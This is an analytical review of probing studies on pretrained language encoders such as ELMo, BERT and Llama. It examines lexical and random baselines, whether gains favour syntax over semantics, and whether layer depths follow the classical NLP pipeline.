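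The encoders differ in design, training task and training text, so the table can't show which of these caused the differences in their scores. Tenney and colleagues did test the effect of training text. GPT was trained on books, while most of the test sentences came from news and the web, so they trained a copy of GPT on the news text used for ELMo. The copy's average score was only 0.15 points higher than the original's.

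### What each baseline isolates

ELMo's lexical baseline, which uses the encoder's own context-free word vectors, scored 92.0 on named entities, since a name like "Disney" nearly always refers to the same kind of thing. It scored 73.6 on core roles, where the words alone often determine the role. Adding context raised ELMo's score to 92.6 on core roles, from 75.4 to 84.1 on non-core roles, and from 75.3 to 84.0 on OntoNotes coreference.

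Some of this gain comes from the network's architecture rather than its training. To measure how much, Tenney and colleagues replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random orthonormal matrices. The resulting network still mixes information from surrounding words into each vector, but in a way that has nothing to do with language. A probe on this random network did significantly better than the lexical baseline, and the trained weights accounted for just over 70% of ELMo's total gain. The remainder doesn't require the encoder to have learned anything about context, because random mixing gives the probe access to other words and the probe learns from the annotated examples how to use them.

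Liu and colleagues got a very different result from an untrained ELMo. With linear probes, its first contextual layer averaged 39.3 across their tasks, well below its own random word vectors (52.1) and GloVe (60.6). The same layer of the trained ELMo averaged 79.1. They had randomised the word vectors too, and they probed this layer without mixing in the others, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable. A linear probe is also probably worse at using scrambled context. The share of a score credited to pretraining may therefore depend on the probe.

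The convolution baseline, which adds neighbouring words, tests how far away the useful context is. Adding one neighbour on each side closed an average of 72% of the gap between the lexical baseline and ELMo across tasks, and adding two closed 79%. On constituents, the wider window matched ELMo, so the type of a phrase seems to depend mostly on nearby words. The convolution fell further behind ELMo on coreference, non-core roles and proto-roles. ELMo's gains on these tasks were mostly smaller, but a larger share of them came from distant words.

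The convolution shows what a probe can learn from nearby words. It learns from the labelled examples, and with two neighbours on each side it has five times as many weights as the projection it replaces. ELMo's vectors may have led to the same answers in a different way, so the result doesn't establish that 79% of what ELMo adds is local.

The dependency scores give more direct evidence of long-range information. Tenney and colleagues grouped the pairs of words by the number of tokens between them. ELMo's F1 fell by only 7 points from adjacent words to words with eight tokens in between, while the scores of the convolutions and the random encoder fell rapidly. The random encoder has the same architecture and word vectors as ELMo, so the gap between them is good evidence that training taught ELMo to carry grammatical information across a sentence.

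Relation classification is supposed to require semantic reasoning, yet ELMo improved on its lexical baseline by 22.1 points, more than on any other task. Many relations have a giveaway word, such as "caused" for a cause-effect relation, which usually lies outside the two spans. When Tenney and colleagues gave the lexical baseline a bag of words, a list of the words in the sentence without their order, it recovered more than 70% of ELMo's gain. Doing well on this task therefore mainly requires information about which words occur nearby, and little understanding of how the two entities are related. The bag of words recovered 20–50% of the gain on named entities and much less on the other tasks.

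### Is the gain larger for syntax than for semantics?

Tenney and colleagues based their conclusion on gains over the lexical baseline. The difficulty is that the baselines start from very different levels. A part-of-speech probe that already scores 90.4 can gain at most 9.6 points, while a constituent probe at 69.1 can gain 30.9. One way to allow for this is to calculate the share of the baseline's errors that context removes:

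$$\text{error removed} = \frac{F_{\text{full}} - F_{\text{lex}}}{100 - F_{\text{lex}}}$$

Context improved ELMo's score by 6.3 points for parts of speech and by 15.4 points, more than twice as much, for constituents. But it removed a larger share of the errors in parts of speech, 66% (6.3 of 9.6 points), compared with 50% (15.4 of 30.9 points) for constituents.

The next table shows both measures for ELMo and BERT-large, each compared with its own lexical baseline. Rounding shifts a few of the gains by 0.1.

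| Task | ELMo: baseline | Gain | Error removed | BERT-large: baseline | Gain | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 90.4 | 6.3 | 66% | 88.1 | 8.8 | 74% |
| Constituents | 69.1 | 15.4 | 50% | 69.0 | 18.0 | 58% |
| Dependencies | 80.4 | 13.6 | 69% | 80.2 | 15.2 | 77% |
| Named entities | 92.0 | 3.5 | 44% | 91.8 | 4.7 | 57% |
| Core roles | 73.6 | 19.0 | 72% | 76.3 | 18.3 | 77% |
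| Non-core roles | 75.4 | 8.8 | 36% | 76.9 | 10.0 | 43% |
| Coreference (OntoNotes) | 75.3 | 8.7 | 35% | 75.7 | 15.7 | 65% |
| Coreference (Winograd) | 54.3 | −0.8 | −2% | 53.0 | 8.4 | 18% |
| Proto-roles (SPR1) | 80.1 | 4.7 | 24% | 79.6 | 6.2 | 30% |
| Proto-roles (SPR2) | 82.1 | 1.0 | 6% | 81.6 | 2.5 | 14% |
| Relations | 55.7 | 22.1 | 50% | 56.2 | 26.2 | 60% |

Relative error is also an imperfect measure, because it treats a perfect score as possible, which is doubtful wherever annotators disagree. They probably disagree more about whether an argument was aware of an event than about whether a word is a noun, so relative error may understate the gains on proto-roles. It also doesn't make encoders comparable, because a weak baseline makes an encoder look as if it has learned more from context. On constituents, CoVe gained 25.4 points over its baseline, GloVe, and removed 58% of GloVe's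 errors, beating ELMo on both measures. But GloVe scored only 56.1, and CoVe's final score is 3 points lower than ELMo's.

The fairest comparison is between tasks with similar baselines. ELMo's baselines for core roles, non-core roles and OntoNotes coreference are within two points of each other, so the choice of measure hardly matters. Context helped about twice as much with core roles as with the other two. Tenney and colleagues attribute this to the close link between core roles and syntax. The subject of an active sentence, for example, is usually the one who acts. If their explanation is right, a gain on a nominally semantic task is evidence for their view that the encoder mostly represents syntax. The conclusion would then also depend on how the tasks are classified, because counting core roles as semantic puts one of the largest gains in the table on the semantic side.

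BERT-large further weakens the contrast between syntactic and semantic tasks. For ELMo, the difference between constituents and coreference, the paper's own examples of the two kinds of task, is clear on either measure. For BERT-large, constituents are ahead by 2.3 points, but coreference is ahead on error removed. Tenney and colleagues added BERT after their original submission, and their conclusion fits the older encoders better.

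Gains are small for both encoders on proto-roles and the Winograd pronouns. Their three datasets are among the four smallest, so the probe might have had too few examples. The relations task also has a small dataset but shows a large gain, though keywords make that task easier. Overall, the results show that these encoders made grammatical relations easy to extract, but they are weak evidence that semantic information was missing.

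### What linear probes missed

Liu and colleagues published their study at about the same time and thought the two sets of results agreed. But their suite includes purely grammatical tasks that gave the encoders trouble. In three of these tasks, the probe has to name the type of phrase one, two or three levels above a word in the sentence's grammatical tree. Linear probes using the best layer of BERT-large for each task scored 96.1, 82.8 and 67.9, compared with 81.8, 54.0 and 41.2 for GloVe. Using BERT's contextual vectors instead of GloVe removed 79% of the errors at the first level but only 45% at the third.

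One of the encoders' largest gains was on a task about meaning, which was to identify what a preposition expresses, such as place ("at this hotel") or time ("in October"). A linear probe on BERT-large scored 90.1, compared with 51.5 for GloVe and 78.3 for the best earlier specialised system. This is an 80% reduction in errors relative to GloVe. "Syntax before semantics" is therefore a poor summary of this suite's results. The encoders did better when the answer depended on a word and its close relations than when it depended on structure further up the syntax tree.

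Liu and colleagues tested whether some of the failures came from the probe or the encoder. They compared a small neural network, which uses one word's vector, with a recurrent probe of about the same size, which also uses the vectors of earlier words. In detecting grammatical errors with ELMo, the recurrent probe scored 48.9 and the small network 47.5, which suggests that the linear probe had done badly because it lacked capacity. In the third-level phrase task, the linear probe scored 67.5, the small network 78.8 and the recurrent probe 85.0. Liu and colleagues infer that ELMo's vectors don't capture the information needed for this task. It is safer to conclude only that the small network couldn't extract this information from a word's own vector, and that using the sentence's vectors together allows a better answer. The recurrent probe also learned from the labels how to combine those vectors.

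The gap was even larger for identifying conjuncts, the phrases that a word like "and" joins. A linear probe on ELMo scored 38.7, while a much larger recurrent model trained on the same vectors scored 87.1. Named entities were another weak point, where BERT-large scored 84.4 and an earlier specialised system scored 91.4. The 84.4 is not directly comparable with Tenney and colleagues' 96.5, because Liu and colleagues' probe had to find the names as well as classify them.

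On coreference, the two studies got different results for ELMo. Liu and colleagues used equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs, and gave their linear probe the two word vectors and their element-by-element product, which helps it compare them. GloVe scored 73.0, ELMo 73.2 and BERT-large 81.2. ELMo appears to add almost nothing to fixed word vectors here, whereas Tenney and colleagues' edge probe gained 8.7 points from it. The datasets generate negative examples differently, but the edge probe also has a hidden layer that it can use to work out the relation. The 8.7 points could reflect information in ELMo that is hard to extract or a relation that the probe learned, and neither study shows which. BERT-large did considerably better than ELMo in both studies.

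### Newer and larger models

The 2019 finding about basic grammar seems to hold for newer models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) probed 25 models, from BERT-base to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. It tested for inflection, such as whether a noun is plural or a verb is in the past tense. For English, linear probes were right about 90–100% of the time at every depth. Across the models and languages tested, accuracy was 40 to 60 percentage points higher than on randomly assigned labels. The study covers only single words, so it doesn't show whether larger models represent roles or coreference any better.

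Zhou and colleagues ran the edge probing suite on three frozen models: BERT-base, T5-base (which pairs an encoder with a text generator) and a version of Llama-3-8B further trained to let each token draw on the words to its right. Adding MLP layers raised the average score by 4.5 points for BERT, 5.8 for T5 and 3.1 for Llama. A graph network, which also passes information along the sentence's grammatical structure, raised it by only 3.7, 4.7 and 1.8 points.

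| Task | BERT-base | BERT-base with MLP | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B with MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 81.9 | 86.4 | 80.8 | 84.0 |
| Constituents | 54.4 | 61.2 | 55.6 | 61.1 |
| Dependencies | 57.5 | 66.6 | 58.8 | 64.3 |
| Named entities | 85.9 | 87.3 | 69.6 | 74.0 |
| Semantic roles | 26.2 | 29.2 | 22.2 | 23.9 |
| Coreference | 89.1 | 90.8 | 80.2 | 82.8 |
| Proto-roles (SPR2) | 40.4 | 42.3 | 41.9 | 42.4 |
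| Relations | 67.9 | 75.6 | 61.7 | 62.8 |
| **Average** | 62.9 | 67.4 | 58.8 | 61.9 |

Zhou and colleagues reported a score of 26.2 for BERT on semantic roles, while Tenney and colleagues reported 91.3 for the same model. The scores aren't directly comparable because Zhou and colleagues used macro-averaged F1, which weights every label equally, and Tenney and colleagues used micro-averaged F1, which weights every edge equally. If 90 edges have label A, 10 have label B, and a probe always answers A, its micro F1 is 0.90, but its macro F1 is 0.47, the average of 0.95 for A and zero for B. Zhou and colleagues' version of the role task has 138 labels, many of them presumably rare.

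Llama has about 70 times as many parameters as BERT-base but scored lower on five of the eight tasks. This doesn't show that Llama knows less about language, because the probe used only the first token of each span and the model's final output, and middle layers often hold more of this information. The ranking also depends on the probe. Adding the MLP raised T5's average from 58.7 to 64.5, moving it from below to above BERT's average without an MLP. The study also has no lexical baseline, so readers can't calculate how much of any score comes from context. It therefore can't confirm or refute the 2019 pattern, although it uses the same tasks.

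Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, asked whether models learn semantic roles from predicting words. They trained four small left-to-right transformers on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia and tested them on QA-SRL, a dataset that expresses roles as questions. For the sentence "The dog took a long walk in the park", the answer to "Who took a walk?" is "the dog". The probe uses two linear functions to score each token as the possible start or end of the answer. This is harder than edge probing because the probe has to find the phrase as well as identify its role.

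Each pretrained model was compared with a random network of the same design and with a version trained fully on the task. The scores are F1, which measures the overlap between the predicted and correct answers.

| Transformer parameters | Random | Pretrained, frozen | Fully trained on the task | Gain over random with word vectors also frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 | −0.5 |
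| 3.2 million | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 | 0.5 |
| 18.9 million | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 | 2.7 |
| 56.7 million | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 | 3.6 |

Pretraining appears to add 12 to 19 points. In this comparison, however, Griffiths and Musolesi froze the transformer layers but let the word vectors keep learning from the role questions. They call this a linear probe, although the largest model's word vectors contain about 23 million trainable numbers. They trained the word vectors because the input separates the question from the sentence with a marker whose meaning the model had never learned. When they froze every word vector except the marker's, the gain fell to 3.6 points for the largest model and was indistinguishable from zero for the two smallest.

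The stricter test probably underestimates what the models know, since the frozen layers have to connect a question with its answer without having been trained to do so. In a separate test, Griffiths and Musolesi probed each layer of the pretrained models before any training on roles. The contextual layers scored about 10 points higher than the word vectors, which serve as a rough lexical baseline. Together, the results suggest that pretraining gives small models some information about roles, but much less than training on the task does. The largest model they trained is smaller than BERT-base, and the largest existing model they tested had 410 million parameters, so the study can't show what happens at the scale of current systems.

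Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, tested larger models on sentences whose roles can't be guessed from the words alone, as they often can in ordinary text about, say, a boy and a ball. They wrote 94 sentences in which either person could plausibly act, such as "the lawyer saved the author". They compared each with a passive version that has the same meaning ("the author was saved by the lawyer") and an active version with the roles reversed ("the author saved the lawyer"). If a model's vectors mainly reflect who did what, the original's vector should be closer to the passive version's than to the reversed version's.

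In BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Persimmon (8 billion), the similarity between sentence representations followed grammatical form rather than roles (who did what), unlike human participants' judgements. Denning and colleagues also found little evidence of role information in any subset of the hidden units. Some attention heads, which move information between tokens, did track roles reliably regardless of grammatical form. The models could therefore extract who did what, but this information had little influence on their overall representation of the sentence.

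This agrees with the 2019 conclusion about syntax, but it doesn't overturn the high edge probing scores on core roles. The main analysis used one vector for the whole sentence, while an edge probe uses the vectors of the verb and its argument. Those vectors could contain role information that hardly affects the sentence vector. The more serious implication is that a probe could score above 90 on the OntoNotes test data and still fail on reversible sentences, if the words or the grammatical subject are enough to identify most roles in that data.

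*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tests the largest model in these studies, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, on texts that describe operations on boxes and their contents. The task is close to coreference, since the model has to keep track of the same box through several mentions. One probe predicted which objects a box contained with 85% accuracy. But it found only 51% of the objects that were present, and only 15% of its "present" answers were correct, which gives an F1 of about 0.23. Most objects are absent from most boxes, so accuracy alone made the probe look far more successful than it was. The training gave extra weight to the rarer answer, which may have encouraged false alarms, but the probe still missed about half of the objects.

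## Do a model's layers follow the order of the classical NLP pipeline?

Before neural networks took over, natural language processing (NLP) systems usually analysed text in stages. One program tagged the parts of speech, another used the tags to parse the sentence, and others then handled named entities, semantic roles and coreference. Researchers call this sequence the classical NLP pipeline. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, reported that BERT's layers follow roughly the same order, even though nobody had trained BERT on these tasks. Their edge probes could extract parts of speech at the shallowest depth, then syntax and entities, then semantic roles, then coreference.

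The finding matters for the dispute over probes because comparing layers partly controls for what the probe learns. The probe's design and the annotated examples stay the same at every depth, so if a task becomes easier at a certain layer, that layer is probably the cause. But this doesn't show that the layers work like the stages of a pipeline. Later studies of BERT have largely reproduced the measurements but disputed what they mean.

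### Two ways to give a task a depth

One measure comes from scalar mixing, the weighted average that turns a token's vectors from all layers into a single input for the probe:

$$e_i = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s^{(\ell)} h_i^{(\ell)}, \qquad s = \text{softmax}(a)$$

Here $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the vector of token $i$ at layer $\ell$, layer 0 is the table of word pieces, and the probe learns the numbers $a$ and the overall scale $\gamma$. Because the weights sum to 1, one can calculate their average position, called the centre of gravity:

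$$E_s[\ell] = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell \cdot s^{(\ell)}$$

In a toy encoder with three layers above its word vectors, a probe that learns the weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for layers 0 to 3 has a centre of gravity of 0 + 0.2 + 0.6 + 1.2 = 2.0.

The other measure uses a series of probes. One gets only layer 0, the next gets a mixture of layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the full encoder. The gain from layer $\ell$ is the improvement in score when the probe gets that layer as well, and the expected layer is the average depth of the gains:

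$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = \text{Score}(P^{(\ell)}) - \text{Score}(P^{(\ell-1)}), \qquad E_\Delta[\ell] = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \cdot \Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

Suppose the toy encoder's cumulative scores are 70, 80, 86 and 88. The gains at layers 1, 2 and 3 are 10, 6 and 2, so the expected layer is (10 × 1 + 6 × 2 + 2 × 3) / 18 = 28/18, or about 1.56.

The same encoder therefore has a depth of 1.56 on one measure and 2.0 on the other. The gains measure how many more examples a probe gets right with one more layer, while the weights show which layers a probe relies on when it can use all of them. Layer 3 could add only 2 points to the score and still get the largest weight if it contained the information from layers 1 and 2 in a cleaner form, along with what the probe needs for a few hard examples.

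A mixing weight multiplies a layer's vectors, so a layer with vectors twice as long needs only half the weight to contribute as much. Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, warn that conclusions from mixing weights can be misleading because vector lengths differ between layers. This matters less when comparing tasks, because a layer's vector lengths are the same for every task.

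Gains can be negative because an extra layer can make the probe overfit. This should be impossible if the score measured only the available information, since each probe has access to everything the previous one had. For example, scores of 80, 82, 81 and 81 for layers 0 to 3 give an expected layer of 0, although the only improvement came from layer 1. Such drops matter most for tasks where the total gain is small.

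### The results for BERT-large

The last row of the table shows the value each measure would have if the gains or weights were the same at every layer of this 24-layer encoder.

| Task | Expected layer | Centre of gravity |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 3.39 | 11.68 |
| Constituents | 3.79 | 13.06 |
| Dependencies | 5.69 | 13.75 |
| Named entities | 4.64 | 13.16 |
| Semantic roles | 6.54 | 13.63 |
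| Coreference | 9.47 | 15.80 |
| Proto-roles | 9.93 | 12.72 |
| Relations | 9.40 | 12.83 |
| *Evenly spread* | *12.50* | *12.00* |

The tasks' expected layers roughly follow the order of the pipeline, although named entities come before dependencies. Their centres of gravity follow it less clearly. Parts of speech are the shallowest task and coreference the deepest, but the four tasks from constituents to semantic roles are within 0.7 of a layer of each other. Proto-roles and relations, two of the most semantic tasks, come before all four.

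For many tasks, the gains were largest in layers 1 to 7, while the weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney, Das and Pavlick attribute the early gains to shallow statistics, such as which role a word usually fills, which let a probe guess the answer to most examples. Only the harder examples need the deeper layers. The expected layer therefore mostly reflects the easy examples, which makes it weaker evidence for a pipeline, since guessing from word statistics doesn't require the earlier stages to have finished.

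They also measured how concentrated each task was, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its weights and an even distribution:

$$K(s) = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s^{(\ell)} \log\left[(L+1)\, s^{(\ell)}\right]$$

This is zero when every layer has the same weight and grows as the weight becomes concentrated in a few layers. The toy weights above give 0.11 with natural logarithms, while putting all the weight on one of the four layers would give 1.39. The weights tended to be concentrated in a few layers for syntactic tasks but were close to even for relations and proto-roles, where the probes solved the harder examples gradually across nearly all the layers. Tenney, Das and Pavlick left open whether BERT has trouble representing these properties or whether semantic information is inherently harder to localise.

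The order holds only on average. In a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked" Toronto in the playoffs, the probes at shallow depths labelled "Toronto" as a place. Deeper in the network, the role probe labelled it as the thing being smoked, and the entity probe then switched to organisation, the correct label for a team. In another sentence, the shallow probes labelled "today" in "china today" as a date giving the time of an event. At greater depths, they labelled "china today" as an organisation, apparently a broadcaster, and then as the agent of the verb.

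Tenney, Das and Pavlick read these examples as signs that BERT revises low-level decisions using higher-level information, which a strict pipeline can't do. The examples are suggestive, but each depth has its own trained probe, so some of the switching may come from differences between probes. Two sentences also can't show how often such revision happens.

The paper describes its work as exploratory and covers a single type of encoder. It also acknowledges that a pattern may be present even if a probe doesn't find it, and that detecting a pattern doesn't show how the model uses it.

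### Late or spread out?

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, checked the claim by numbering the eight tasks from parts of speech to relations and correlating these numbers with the two measures. The correlation was very strong for the expected layer (r = 0.933) but weak for the centre of gravity (r = 0.319, p = 0.44), where it could easily be due to chance.

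The weak result depends heavily on proto-roles and relations, which have no obvious place in the classical sequence. Without them, the correlation between the classical order and the centre of gravity is about 0.87 for the remaining six tasks. Most of that correlation comes from parts of speech and coreference. The mixing weights give some support to the idea that tags come early and coreference late, but little evidence about the steps in between.

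A more serious problem is that a task's expected layer can be higher because its gains are spread more evenly over the layers. Perfectly even gains over 24 layers would give an expected layer of 12.5, and all eight tasks in the table are below that value. Coreference, at 9.47, could therefore have most of its gains near layer 9 or have gains scattered over the whole network. Niu and colleagues found that the KL divergence of the gains from an even distribution tracks the pipeline order almost as well as the expected layer does (r = −0.869), which means that tasks later in the pipeline tend to have more evenly spread gains.

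The second description fits better. For every task, the largest single gain was in one of the first four layers, and for six of the eight it was in the very first. Niu and colleagues conclude that the data are equally consistent with surface, syntactic and semantic information running in parallel through all the layers, with the semantic information more evenly dispersed. They also object to averaging layer numbers, because the numbers only give an order and the step from layer 3 to layer 4 may not be comparable to the step from 20 to 21. That objection seems less important, since the average is still a usable summary of depth if it isn't read as the layer where the information is located.

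Niu and colleagues applied similar tests to a 2019 study by Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah, another much-cited source of the pipeline view. That study probed BERT-base for ten properties of whole sentences. It included two surface properties, such as sentence length, three syntactic ones, such as whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, and five it called semantic, such as the tense of the main verb. Niu and colleagues compared each task's best layer with its supposed level using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and around 0 when they are unrelated. τ was 0.596 for all ten tasks but only 0.269 without the two surface tasks. All three syntactic tasks and four of the five semantic tasks did best somewhere between layers 6 and 9.

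The best layer is also an unstable measure. On the tense task, accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points between layers 6 and 11. Niu and colleagues therefore built their own probe, GridLoc, which learns weights for both layers and token positions, and these weights can differ for each sentence. Averaged over the test sentences, its layer weights had a τ of 0.503 with the full order and 0.134 without the surface tasks. The layer with the highest weight varied from sentence to sentence, by an amount that depended on the probe's random initialisation. On this evidence, BERT handles surface properties earlier than the rest, but syntax and semantics aren't clearly separated by layer.

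### Could difficulty alone produce the order?

Tasks later in the pipeline are mostly harder, so the order might reflect difficulty and nothing else. A simple model shows that this is possible. Suppose every layer does the same kind of work, and each one lets the probe solve a fixed share $q$ of the examples that it will eventually solve but hasn't yet. The gains are then proportional to

$$q\,(1-q)^{\ell-1}$$

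In a 24-layer encoder, the expected layer is 2.0 for an easy task with $q = 0.5$ and 7.9 for a hard task with $q = 0.1$. It approaches 12.5 as $q$ approaches zero. The tasks appear at different depths, although no layer specialises in either. The model also gives every task its largest gain in layer 1 and spreads the gains for harder tasks over more layers, which is close to what Niu and colleagues found. But it can't account for the mixing weights. Coreference has a centre of gravity of 15.80, which suggests that the upper half of the network is particularly useful for that task.

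A task's final score doesn't reliably show this kind of difficulty. Probes on BERT-large scored lower on constituents than on dependencies or ordinary coreference, yet constituents have almost the lowest expected layer. Many of the probes' errors on constituents persist at every layer, but the ones that context can fix disappear in the early layers.

The distance to the useful context may be a better explanation, since a baseline that used only nearby words matched ELMo on constituents but not on coreference. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) tested the effect of distance on BERT-base in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*. They defined the context length of an example as the number of tokens from the start of its earlier span to the end of its later one. In "I eat strawberry ice cream", the edge between "eat" and "strawberry ice cream" has a context length of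 4. They trained probes on all the data for seven tasks (the original eight without parts of speech), then calculated the expected layer separately for test examples of different context lengths.

Slobodkin and colleagues found that the expected layer for coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations rose as they included longer examples. This can reverse the apparent order of two tasks. Suppose entities have an expected layer of 3 for short examples and 6 for long ones, while dependencies have 2 and 5, so entities come later at each length. If 90% of the entities are short and 90% of the dependencies are long, and the gains are equally large, the averages are 3.3 for entities and 4.7 for dependencies, and dependencies seem to come later. In Slobodkin and colleagues' actual results, dependencies had the lower expected layer in every range of lengths, but they appeared to come later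 when the test data contained only dependencies of length 9 or more and only entities of length 3 to 5.

By varying the mixture of lengths for each task, Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 different orders of the seven tasks, including one in which relations come before named entities and proto-roles come last. Seven tasks can be arranged in 5,040 ways, so about 96% of the possible orders never appeared, even with extreme mixtures. Some of the ordering therefore holds regardless of length, but the full order can't be read reliably from a dataset without controlling for length. When they gave both tasks in a pair the same distribution of lengths, the gap between the tasks' expected layers changed by as much as 1.24 layers, and some pairs swapped places. A change of that size is often enough to matter in BERT-base, which has 12 layers.

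Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022) measured how much information each layer adds relative to the previous one. They used two pairs of syntactic tasks, each with a simpler and a more complex task, and found the expected order in only one pair. The first layers added the most information by their measures, which suggests that much of what the probes rely on is fairly low-level.

Difficulty could thus produce most of the pattern in the expected layers, but the evidence doesn't show that it did. Distance is also hard to separate from the nature of a task. Coreference links expressions that are often far apart, so a model that needs several layers to connect distant words will resolve coreference late. One could call this a confound, as Slobodkin and colleagues do, or part of what makes coreference a higher-level task. Either way, the effect of distance gives no reason to think the later layers use the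 results of parsing as their input, which is what the word "pipeline" implies.

### Other languages, encoders and annotation schemes

The rough order isn't specific to English. de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, probed a Dutch BERT and multilingual BERT for parts of speech, dependencies, named entities and coreference in Dutch. Both models broadly reproduced the earlier pattern, but the multilingual model's mixing weights always peaked at an earlier layer than the Dutch model's. The researchers suggest that a model with a large vocabulary shared between 104 languages may have to start converting its abstractions back into word pieces sooner.

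In the same study, de Vries and colleagues trained a separate part-of-speech probe on each layer of each model, 26 probes in all. Every probe was right on 85% of the test tokens, including those given only the context-free word vectors. The differences between layers therefore came entirely from the other 1,720 tokens. Among these, probes identified nouns well from early on, while scores for verbs kept improving for more layers. Scores for adjectives and adverbs fell in the later layers, where the two became harder to tell apart. Scores for closed classes, such as determiners and pronouns, improved for about six layers and then stayed level. Part-of-speech tagging, the pipeline's first stage, therefore has no single place in the network.

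Changing the type of encoder has a larger effect. Fayyaz and colleagues probed two models related to BERT. ELECTRA, which is trained to detect words that another network has replaced, tended to encode linguistic knowledge in deeper layers than BERT. XLNet, which is trained to predict words in shuffled orders, concentrated it in earlier layers. The depth at which a property appears therefore depends partly on the training task, so a layer number found for BERT shouldn't be carried over to another model.

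The result can also depend on the scheme linguists use to label a property. Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020), in *A Matter of Framing*, probed BERT for semantic roles under several annotation schemes. In "Maria bought a car", PropBank labels Maria A0 and the car A1, while FrameNet calls them the buyer and the goods. The relations are the same, but FrameNet's labels require more knowledge about buying. Kuznetsov and Gurevych found that the scheme affected where in BERT the role information appeared, and that even different implementations of the same scheme gave somewhat different results. The position of 6.54 in the table is therefore for PropBank's roles, not semantic roles in general.

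The ranking of layers can also depend on the score. Hewitt and Liang found that ELMo's layers rank differently for part-of-speech tagging when one subtracts the probe's accuracy on randomly assigned labels from its tagging accuracy.

### What newer studies add

*How Is BERT Surprised?* (2021) found some support for an order without training a classifier on linguistic labels. It fitted a Gaussian distribution to the vectors at each layer and measured how improbable the vectors became when a sentence contained an anomaly. In RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, grammatical anomalies stood out at earlier layers than semantic ones, and violations of common sense didn't stand out at any intermediate layer. Because no probe could have learned the task from annotation, the difference in depth is better evidence about the model. However, the evidence concerns anomalies, and an encoder could detect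 a wrong verb ending without having parsed the sentence.

*Derivational Probing* (2025) looked inside one stage of the pipeline to see in what order BERT builds a parse. It used a structural probe, which learns a matrix $B$ such that the distance between two transformed word vectors,

$$d_B(h_i, h_j) = \lVert B h_i - B h_j \rVert_2$$

matches the number of steps between the words in the sentence's dependency tree. Joining the words by the shortest possible connections then recovers the tree. In "The concert caused a major stir", the small structures are phrases such as "a major stir", and the large structure joins "caused" to "concert" and "stir". Using the expected layer, with the share of correctly recovered links as the score, the researchers measured how deep in the network each structure emerged.

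In both sizes of BERT, and in all four types of sentence tested, the small phrases emerged first and the overall clause last, as the pipeline view would predict. But the links in the overall clause are usually longer. "Caused" is three words from "stir", while the links inside "a major stir" span only one or two. The study didn't control for distance, so Slobodkin and colleagues' objection applies here too. In GPT-2, the small and large structures emerged at about the same depth, so the bottom-up order isn't a general property of transformers.

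The study also tested whether this timing affects the model's behavior. BERT-base preferred the grammatical version of 984 out of 1,000 sentences such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes", and BERT-large preferred it in 983. The overall clause tended to form too early in BERT-base's failures and too late in BERT-large's. The researchers suggest that there is an optimal range of layers in between, but this is more a hypothesis than a finding, because the models had only 16 and 17 failures and showed opposite patterns.

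Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on what transformers know about syntax. In the 56 probing studies that reported where syntactic information was easiest to extract, it was most often in the middle layers. This is compatible with the low expected layers in the table, because most of the gains can come early while small improvements continue until the middle of the network. According to the review, these studies usually describe encoding in the middle layers as "stronger, rather than exclusive". Graichen and colleagues favour a gradual change in representations, with overlapping stages, over a strict pipeline of separate modules.

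The review can't show whether semantics comes after syntax, because it covers only syntax and a few phenomena on its border with semantics. It mostly covers old models, with BERT and its variants accounting for 58% of the results. Studies also differ in where they draw the line between "middle" and "upper" layers.

The closest thing to a direct test on larger models is Li and Subramani's study of 25 models, formerly titled *Echoes of BERT*. Its main text now compares two properties of single words, inflection and the lemma, or dictionary form ("walk" for "walked"). Linear probes identified the lemma with 80–100% accuracy in the first layers, but accuracy declined with depth in every model. In DeBERTa-v3-large, a later relative of BERT, it fell from about 90% to 30%. Inflection stayed easy to extract throughout. Small neural networks lost less accuracy on lemmas than linear probes did, so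 the later layers still held some of the information in a form that linear probes couldn't use.

The decline fits the broad idea that early layers process individual words, and it holds for models of up to 8 billion parameters. Task difficulty could again explain part of the contrast between lemmas and inflection, because a lemma probe chooses between thousands of words and an inflection probe between a few categories. Probing for these two properties doesn't test the later steps of the pipeline, so it remains unclear whether semantic roles and coreference emerge after syntax in models of this size.

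## Can the probe learn the task by itself?

Some of a probe's score can come from its own training examples rather than from the encoder. To measure how much, Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, probed LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, that still had their random starting weights. They compared these with LSTMs trained to translate, predict words, predict neighbouring sentences or reproduce their input. The probe had one hidden layer of 1,000 units. It assigned each word either a part of speech (45 tags) or a supertag, one of 1,327 categories that also record how a word combines with the phrases around it.

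The table gives accuracies. The last column is the accuracy from always giving a word the tag it had most often in the training data.

| Task | Training sentences used | Untrained encoder, first layer | Best trained encoder | Most frequent tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 100% | 93.8 | 97.0 | 89.9 |
| Parts of speech | 10% | 90.6 | 96.1 | 88.6 |
| Parts of speech | 1% | 74.5 | 94.8 | 81.8 |
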